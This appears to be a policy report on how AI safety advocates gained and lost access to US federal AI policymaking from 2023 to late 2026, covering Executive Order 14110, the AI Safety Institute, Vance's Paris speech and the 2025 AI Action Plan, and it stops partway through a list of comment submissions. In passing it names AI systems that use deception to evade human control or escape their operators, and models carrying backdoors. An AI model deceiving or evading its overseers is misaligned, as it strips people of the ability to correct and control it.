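# AI safety advocates and policymaking in the second Trump administration

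## Who the AI safety advocates are and what access they had before 2025

AI safety advocates are people, non-profit organisations and company staff who press governments to act against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms that concern them include a terrorist using an AI model to design a pathogen, an automated attack on a power grid, and a system escaping its operators' control. Most of their proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A common proposal is that someone outside the company should test such a model before its public release.

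During Joe Biden's presidency, these advocates had unusually good access to federal policymaking. They lost much of it after Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025 with appointees who wanted to speed up the industry and undo Biden's rules. In 2026 safety testing returned to the White House agenda, mostly as a national security issue, but it is less clear whether the advocates regained their access.

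### The advocates and their quarrels

Much of the money on the non-profit side came from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the foundation. Politico traced its grants in an October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public letter that May on the risk of human extinction from AI, received $5.2 million. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million over several years. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use data to work out where donations do the most good. Some effective altruists rank AI among the gravest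 threats to humanity.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matters most among the companies, and it presents itself to the public as cautious. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai consider its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons part of its brand. Anthropic also had personal and financial ties to the non-profits. Moskovitz invested early, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, became a trustee of the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. Yet Anthropic often stands apart from the rest of its industry. The AI Daily Brief (2026), a newsletter, noted that nearly every major technology company signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, and that Anthropic did not. Days later, technology employees published an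 appeal for government help in pacing AI development, so employees can disagree with their companies about policy.

OpenAI is a borderline case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress in 2023 to license developers of advanced AI, but Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* describes a lasting disagreement between the two companies' leaders over how to balance safety against speed.

The advocates also disagreed about licensing. Matheny recommended it to Congress, and his colleague Jeff Alstott sent a detailed proposal for it to about 40 congressional staff members of both parties. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed the idea because it "looks like picking winners". Some campaigners wanted all progress toward human-level AI to halt at once. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against calling for a pause now, though it accepts that even slightly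 larger models add to the danger. It argues that a pause in only some countries would push researchers elsewhere, and that a ban on large training runs wouldn't stop other kinds of improvement, so progress might come in a rush once the ban ended. Advocates can therefore react in opposite ways to the same federal decision.

Outside critics had two complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on extinction would draw lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing would entrench the largest firms. This second worry is called regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules for its own benefit, often against smaller rivals. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules aimed only at frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. His answer holds for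 a rule with a high threshold, but less well for a start-up that hopes to build a frontier model itself.

### What they got under Biden

Anthropic's chief executive was among the heads of four AI companies who met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris in May 2023. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, to protect their unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. The text, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), contains no penalty for a company that breaks the commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence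 Companies* (2023).

Executive Order 14110 went further. An executive order is a written presidential instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with this one on his first day back, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and its full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 mattered most to the advocates. In it Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence, and told the Commerce Secretary to make developers of the largest models report three things to the government:

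- their training plans, and how they protect the training process;
- who holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone needs to run a copy), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

Until Commerce chose its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order gave three examples of dangerous models: one that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, one that enables powerful cyber attacks, and one that uses deception to evade human control. The third example came directly from the advocates' concerns.

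Still, section 4.2 only required developers to inform the government. It created no licence and gave no official the power to stop a release. *On the Executive Order*, a close reading on the forum LessWrong, says the order "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from within government. Safety was one of the order's eight principles, which also included workers' interests, civil rights and privacy. The reporting did begin. Raul and Mushka, in *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy*, cite a White House announcement that agencies had met every 90-day deadline, and note that developers of the most powerful systems already had to send Commerce their safety test results.

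Two days after the order, Harris announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes technical standards. The institute was to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", according to the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The unit still exists, but Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

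### Four forms of access

Advocates are sidelined when they lose access to decisions, which is different from being heard and then losing the argument. Dividing access into four forms helps distinguish the two cases.

Holding a government post is the easiest kind of access to check. Matheny served in senior White House roles from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which an outside employer usually keeps paying someone who works for the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes records the newspaper obtained, which show that in Buchanan's case the government reimbursed Georgetown University each month. AISI's leadership was mixed. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director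 and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In 2024 Paul Christiano, a researcher well known for his warnings about AI catastrophe, became its head of AI safety. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece, treated his appointment as proof of infiltration.

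Fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had funded from the start, worked below that level. They had posts in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and in the offices of the three senators closest to the Senate leadership's AI bill. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, called this covert influence. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document only partly supports his account. In it, the foundation welcomed candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but said that it expected no particular worldview. The fellows' posts show that they had access, but not what they argued for.

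Consultation includes meetings, hearings and advisory bodies. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June 2023, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders a few weeks later. Commerce held an AISI workshop that November and thanked its outside guests for their earlier help with NIST's risk guidelines, according to prepared remarks from NIST (2023). Executive Order 14110 also set up an advisory board on AI safety and security at the Department of Homeland Security, with seats for industry and academia. When Trump announced a new AI task force in October 2026, he said it would reach out to public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That promise is weaker evidence than a record of consultation, and confirming that the outreach took place would require a list of the task force's meetings.

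An institution with a safety mandate, such as AISI, can keep its staff, budget and test results through a change of minister, but it can also lose its safety work and survive only in name.

Advocates care most about the form of access in which their proposals are adopted, but adoption is the worst single measure of access. RAND played a large part in drafting the reporting requirements of Executive Order 14110, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which relays Politico's reporting. But those requirements did not include licensing, which RAND's own chief executive had recommended. Bruce Reed, a veteran Democratic policy aide, led the work on the order, and *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* traces the White House's approach to his and Biden's distrust of Big Tech. So even at the peak of their access, advocates contributed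 provisions to policies that other people led.

In late 2026, access through institutions faded while Anthropic's own access continued. On 3 December, Anthropic met Trump's task force, along with five other companies that had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits in September (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them). A month earlier, the Associated Press had found that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic may have been invited because of its size rather than its views on safety.

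### Why the change is hard to judge

A new president from the other party replaces most of the previous president's advisers in any field. Buchanan said that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and nobody would have expected him to stay. We can therefore learn little from his departure, but more from who took over such jobs and from any decision to remove technical staff who would normally outlast an election. Buchanan also pointed out that Biden and Trump had both used the same personnel law to hire AI experts, so experts could still enter government that way.

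The advocates' access before 2025 was also unusually high by earlier standards, since AISI did not exist until November 2023. In Congress, they were losing influence well before Trump won. Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign against strict rules for advanced models, led by IBM and Meta with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had been "freaked out" by frontier models a year earlier, now wanted someone to name the specific harm before he would legislate. The same year, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to federal agencies to complain that AI fellows were serving their funders. Comparing 2025 only with 2023 would make a decline that had already begun look like the new administration's doing.

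It is also hard to credit safety advocates with policies that other groups support. Controls on the export of advanced chips to China are the clearest case. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* observes that both effective altruists and national security hawks concerned about the Chinese military favour them. If a government tightens these controls, safety advocates may be pleased even though nobody consulted them. Testing models for help with bioweapons or cyber attacks also appeals to both groups. Showing that the advocates influenced a decision requires evidence about the process, such as a draft, a meeting, or a named official who took up their argument.

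### The officials

In January 2025 Trump told his advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order (Federal Register, 2025). By October 2026 the head of the intelligence agencies had taken over the lead on AI, with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its members.

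- JD Vance, the Vice President, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.
- David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's first "AI czar" and later an outside participant in the task force.
- Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
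- Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, heads the department that houses NIST and the testing unit.
- Susie Wiles, the White House Chief of Staff, is to receive the task force's report together with Trump.
- Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, is a member of the task force, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
- Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, advises the President on cybersecurity, which shared the 2026 testing order with AI in the draft that Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) described in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*.
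- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force and works with a parallel unit at the Justice Department, the subject of Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | U.S. Code |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders a review of actions under Order 14110 and a new AI action plan | Federal Register |
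| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks at the AI Action Summit in Paris | Vance's speech |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames AISI as CAISI | Commerce Department |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | White House |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic's limits on military use lead to a contract dispute | Fudan University |
| April 2026 | CAISI's new director loses the post within days | ABC News |
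| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on the testing of advanced models | The AI Daily Brief |
| 29 September 2026 | The White House presents the accord with six companies and an order on "super intelligence" | Robles |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton | Carter |
| 5 November 2026 | The Justice Department announces its own task force | Engadget |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House task force meets the accord's six signatories | CNA |

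## The first orders and the Vice President's Paris speech

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, along with 77 of Biden's other executive actions. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he justified the whole list by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason that concerned AI.

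The White House gave its reasons three days later, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), it accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and said his requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. "Control" is a strong word for Biden's order, which made developers report to the government but did not require them to get a licence. The White House also presented the new order as a continuation of Trump's first term, when he signed the first executive order on AI (2019) and his administration told agencies how to use the technology (2020).

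The same fact sheet says the second order revoked Biden's. Trump repeated this claim in December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But his letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House gives the correct date of the revocation, 20 January. He sent the letter because Biden's order had amended an older declaration of national emergency over cyber attacks, and he confirmed that the emergency remained in force.

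### What ended, and what went to review

The revocation of Biden's order ended the largest developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department. A later president could impose the same duty again, because the Defense Production Act did not change. The AI Safety Institute remained in place because Commerce had set it up under the department's own authority. The institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order either.

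For everything agencies had already done under Biden's order, Trump set up a review. Its rules are in section 5 of the order, which the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full:

- Trump's advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security identify actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" American dominance in AI.
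- The heads of the agencies concerned suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allows.
- Where that takes time, agencies grant every available exemption in the meantime.

"May be" is a low standard that favours repeal. Still, no earlier action lapsed automatically, so Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025), which described a process for revoking them, was more accurate than the White House fact sheet. Trump defined the goal as dominance that promotes "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", so an official could defend testing whether models help people make bioweapons on national security grounds. Work on loss of human control would have been harder to defend. The only fault in AI systems that Trump mentioned was ideological bias, and the word "safe" appears in his order only in the title of the order he had revoked.

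He gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the President's policies, 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how the government buys and manages AI. He gave the three advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

By the Biden White House's account, agencies had already met the order's 90-day deadlines and companies had begun filing reports. Revoking the order could not undo those filings. Trump did not list the completed safety tasks or the ones he wanted dropped. Apart from the two OMB memoranda, he left those choices to the three advisers and the agency heads. He neither required nor forbade them to consult people outside government.

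### "AI opportunity"

JD Vance explained the new approach to a foreign audience at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He spoke for about 15 minutes and used the word "safety" five times. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the full transcript.

Vance opened by announcing "AI opportunity" as his subject and setting it against AI safety, the theme of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The French hosts had already dropped "safety" from the Paris summit's name. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted a summit about optimism, investment and adoption. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes the same change in the event as a whole. Because the hosts had already moved away from safety, Vance's speech is good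 evidence of Washington's position but weak evidence that Washington moved the international agenda.

Vance then set out four priorities, which the law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) also lists. He said American AI should be the world's gold standard. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". AI should be free of ideological bias and should not be used for censorship. Its growth should favour workers. He said AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about that fear were missing the point.

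None of the four deals with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Vance's examples of bad regulation were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. He did not mention Biden's order, the AI Safety Institute, or testing models before release, so he did not address the advocates' main proposals.

Vance came close to the safety advocates' position on security. He promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Biden had also asked companies, in his executive order, how they protected their model weights. But Vance was thinking of hostile governments, while advocates also worry about what ordinary customers could do with a model, and what a model could do if nobody controlled it.

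The best-known line of the speech came halfway through, in a passage about energy. Vance had just complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He then said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from power plants to chip factories. In context, the line is mainly an argument for building infrastructure. It is still dismissive, because it treats safety work as an alternative to building, when a country can build power plants and also test models for dangerous knowledge of biology.

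Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that "focus matters", and that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

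He conceded that people could think of AI as dangerous and that some of their concerns should survive, but he did not say which concerns or which office would deal with them. His comparison of AI to a sword also leaves out one of the advocates' main fears, that a system could escape its operators' control. A sword is as dangerous as the person holding it, so the remedy is to keep it from enemies. Keeping AI from enemies would do little to prevent a system from escaping the control of its American operators.

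### Do incumbents ask for rules to protect themselves?

Vance's most substantial argument against safety regulation was that those demanding the most aggressive rules were very often "people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Deborah Raji had raised the same worry about regulatory capture in 2023, from a very different political position.

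The argument holds when a rule costs every company about the same. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $4 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $4 million spends half. The large company might accept that expense if it drove the start-up out of business. Vance gave the example of the GDPR, saying that small firms faced endless compliance costs and that some had blocked European users, though he did not claim that large companies had asked for the law. A licence is riskier still, because an official can also delay a rival's product. Sam Altman's 2023 request to Congress for licensing fits Vance's description well.

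A high threshold can reverse the effect, as Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy had argued in defence of rules aimed only at frontier models. The weak point of Biden's order was its second threshold, which applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one and could have reached much smaller developers, perhaps including the "grad students" whom Vance promised not to snuff out.

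Large companies have not taken the positions Vance described, either. IBM and Meta led the 2024 lobbying against strict rules, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed licensing. If self-interest discredits an incumbent's request for rules, it should equally discredit opposition to them. Vance's question is worth asking of any company that lobbies, but answering it requires looking at the details of the rule.

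The argument does not apply directly to a non-profit that sells nothing, because it has no market position to defend, but it might apply indirectly through donors. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for much of the advocacy, was an early investor in Anthropic, so a critic can reasonably ask whether a proposal would help that company. Yet the reporting duty that RAND helped draft with his foundation's money would have applied to Anthropic too. Advocates with no financial interest can also misjudge a rule's effects and accidentally entrench the largest companies. That possibility is a reason to examine their proposals, but it is not evidence that they are dishonest.

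Vance mentioned non-profits once in the speech, when he said that they, along with governments and businesses, had used AI to push "ahistorical social agendas". His example was image generators that depicted George Washington as black. This complaint was about diversity politics and had little to do with groups that worry about engineered pathogens or runaway systems. Vance himself did not accuse safety non-profits of protecting incumbents.

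### The declaration and the delegation

The United States did not sign the summit's closing declaration, but 61 countries and regional blocs did, by CSIS's count, including China. The text called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but CSIS found few concrete actions in it: a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, further work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The wording predated Vance's speech. Four days before he spoke, officials in Brussels had circulated the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to member states for adoption at the summit.

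Washington did not immediately explain its refusal to sign, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, looked for a reason in Vance's remarks on excessive regulation and censorship. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS, a trade publication, that they had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The CSIS account most closely matches the themes of Trump's first orders, but it is also second-hand.

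If that account is right, the US refusal to sign the Paris declaration had little to do with AI safety as the advocates understand it. Britain also declined to sign, and a government spokesman said the text was unclear about global governance and did not properly address harder questions of national security. The Future of Life Institute, a leading safety non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, had urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague and unambitious, but the Trump administration almost certainly had other reasons for refusing.

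The delegation's membership bears more directly on access. Two officials from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accompanied Vance: Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser for AI. An office spokesperson confirmed both names to Reuters. The claim that technical staff from the AI Safety Institute would not attend has weaker sourcing. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff* attributes it to three unnamed people, two of them close to the planning. According to the same report, the administration had cancelled trips by Commerce and Homeland Security Department officials, including the institute's representatives. Neither department responded to Reuters before publication, and the institute made no immediate comment.

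The sources warned against reading too much into this. They thought the absence probably reflected the unfinished transition at Commerce, three weeks after the inauguration, and the institute had no director at the time. The cancellations at Homeland Security also suggest that nobody had singled out the institute, although White House staff did travel during the same transition. The institute's absence was awkward because the United States chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which expected to be present in Paris. Reuters' sources said that American delegates might join the network's discussions. Someone in the administration evidently considered the institute's experts dispensable for this trip, but the report does not show whether the reason was a judgement about safety or travel approvals in a half-staffed department.

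### Reactions

Free-market groups welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day, praised Vance for rejecting European-style regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that a developer should show a technology to be safe before using it widely. R Street prefers "permissionless innovation", in which developers go ahead without approval and governments deal with harms as they appear. If most harms from AI are small and reversible, waiting for them does less damage than blocking useful products. Safety advocates reply that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could not be undone.

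Their own complaints were mostly about the summit as a whole. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "missed opportunity" in a statement that Euronews (2025) quoted. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the economic upheaval ahead. Vance could have agreed with the first, but he and Amodei were far apart on the third. In the statement on its website, Anthropic warned of what might be the largest change to the global labour market in human history, while Vance had just promised that no such change would happen.

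According to CSIS, many civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed by the declaration and the summit's focus on the AI race. Discussion of safety had moved to side events, several of which dealt with loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, spoke at many of the side events. He had coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, published a week earlier. The companies that had made safety commitments at the previous summit, in Seoul, used the main stage to show new products.

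John Tasioulas, an ethicist quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the declaration's shift from existential threats to human rights and the future of work, which safety advocates had lost ground to. He regretted that the United States and Britain had not joined it.

### Reading the texts as evidence

Orders and speeches are good evidence of the priorities officials want to be seen to have. These also identify Biden, European regulators, companies that seek protection through regulation, and authoritarian governments as opponents, but they don't name safety advocates. Vance came closest to mentioning them in his phrase about hand-wringing, so the speech shows indifference to their concerns more clearly than hostility to them as a group.

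The orders and the speech are poor evidence of who took part in decisions. Vance promised American workers "a seat at the table" for all major federal policy decisions, but made no such promise to AI researchers or safety organisations. Trump's advisers could still have consulted safety experts during their review without mentioning it, and they could have ignored the unions despite Vance's promise.

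Officials who disliked safety testing could use the review in Order 14179 to end almost any of Biden's measures, but officials who valued testing could still argue for keeping it. The order alone does not show which group prevailed. The evidence is in the revised memoranda, the testing institute's budget and staffing, and the Action Plan, which the advisers had to submit to Trump by 22 July.

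## The AI Action Plan compared with what safety groups asked for

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), officially titled "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. It lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies, according to the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Most of them concern cutting rules, building data centres and selling American technology. But several closely match requests that AI safety organisations had submitted that March, including government tests for dangerous capabilities and research into how models work.

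### How the White House wrote it

A notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 6 February invited academics, companies, state, local and tribal governments and "any other interested parties" to propose priorities for the AI Action Plan. According to the notice, the plan was meant to secure American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies, so safety groups were responding to a request for ways to speed up AI.

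The comment period closed on 15 March. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, has posted 10,068 responses. The White House announced their publication in April, in *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025).

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at the office, as the primary staff drafter. The signatories were Michael Kratsios, the office's director; David Sacks, the AI czar; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. They launched the plan at a Washington event hosted by the Hill and Valley Forum and the All-In podcast.

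According to the committee's paper, the plan incorporates feedback from more than 10,000 comments. The comment record can't confirm this, because it shows who wrote to the White House but not which comments the drafters read, whom they met or what they changed as a result. Sending a comment is also the weakest form of consultation, because the government doesn't have to reply.

### Deregulation, data centres and exports

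The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

The AI Action Plan began with deregulation. It quoted Vance's argument in Paris that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents, and said that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It called for OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to work with agencies to repeal rules that do so unnecessarily. The Federal Trade Commission was to review the investigations it had opened under Biden for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". States with burdensome AI laws could lose some federal funding. OMB had already revised the two memoranda, as Trump had told it to in January, and the plan praised it for easing Biden's rules on how agencies use AI.

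The AI Action Plan's slogan for infrastructure is "Build, Baby, Build!" The plan proposes exempting routine data-centre work from full environmental review, opening federal land to data centres and power plants, keeping existing power plants running, and connecting reliable new ones to the grid sooner.

Under the plan's export policy, the government would help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to friendly countries, which might otherwise buy from China. It would also try harder to keep advanced chips from adversaries by exploring features that reveal a chip's location and by controlling exports of more components used in chipmaking machines.

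### Ideological neutrality

The AI Action Plan recommended that agencies buy large language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI.

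Trump put the purchasing rule into effect the same day with an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", as CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes. According to the House committee's summary, agency heads may buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A developer can meet the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information about the model, such as evaluation results.

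The administration argues that a government may decide what it buys, and that an official who asks a model a factual question should get a factual answer. The order does not stop a company from selling a different model to everyone else, and disclosure is a fairly easy way to comply. But neutrality is hard to judge, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about which answers are biased. The administration objects to "top-down" bias while removing climate change from a risk guide, so critics can reply that it is imposing some bias of its own.

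The order matters to safety advocates mainly as a precedent, because Trump showed he was willing to make federal contracts conditional on how companies build frontier models. Some safety groups had asked him to set similar conditions concerning bioweapons.

### The safety provisions

The plan's passage on research would not look out of place in a safety organisation's own report. The drafters wrote that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They recommended a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would cover three subjects:

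- interpretability, or working out how a model arrives at its outputs;
- control, which the House committee defines as ensuring that AI systems remain in human control;
- adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs that an attacker designs to make a system fail.

The AI Action Plan would also give the same subjects priority in the government's next strategic plan for AI research, and have academics test AI systems for weaknesses at a hackathon. It justifies these measures on military grounds, because commanders can't rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. Safety advocates also worry that such a system might act against its operators. The research would help with both problems, but the Action Plan attaches no budget to it.

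The AI Action Plan states that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" through cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to help. Companies would not be required to take part, and the plan does not call for the pre-release testing that advocates wanted. CAISI would also examine foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to manipulate them.

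A separate chapter covers the science of evaluation. CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year, and regulators would "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations but that its findings could lead other agencies to do so.

The AI Action Plan's biosecurity provisions concern companies that make DNA to order. Careful companies check both the requested genetic sequence and the customer before shipping anything. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that make both checks, and it calls for the government to enforce this instead of accepting an institution's word. The requirement would not cover laboratories without federal funding. OSTP would also help suppliers share information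 about suspicious customers, which would make it harder for someone turned away by one company to buy from another.

The AI Action Plan addresses the possibility that an AI system fails and disrupts a critical service. NIST would work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and equipment for incident response teams. The government's cybersecurity agency would add AI to its instructions for handling incidents, and security officers would consult CAISI, among others. A new centre under the Department of Homeland Security would share information about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure. Agencies would "encourage" the sharing of information about vulnerabilities, but no company would have to report an incident.

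### Duties and recommendations

The plan imposes no legal duties. Its actions all appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery calls them "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*.

Among the safety provisions, DNA screening comes closest to a binding requirement, because laboratories would have to comply once agencies wrote it into the terms of the laboratories' grants. The provisions on research, evaluation and incident response assign work to agencies but set no deadlines and no penalties for failing to do it. None of these provisions would restore the reporting requirement in Biden's order.

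Trump turned parts of the plan into binding instructions on the day of publication. He signed orders on neutrality, exporting American AI and faster permits for large data centres, but none on testing, biosecurity or research into control. This shows fairly well which parts he considered urgent, although testing needed a new order less than biosecurity or control research did, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already assigned CAISI in June to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

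### Four sets of requests

The published comments make it possible to check the plan against what advocates wanted. Four of them cover a good range of opinion:

- Anthropic (2025) wrote on 6 March as a developer of frontier models. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, considered biology and cybersecurity the most plausible sources of catastrophe over the next four years.
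- Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which was the most worried of the four about losing control of AI.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) comes from a research non-profit that concentrates on national security.

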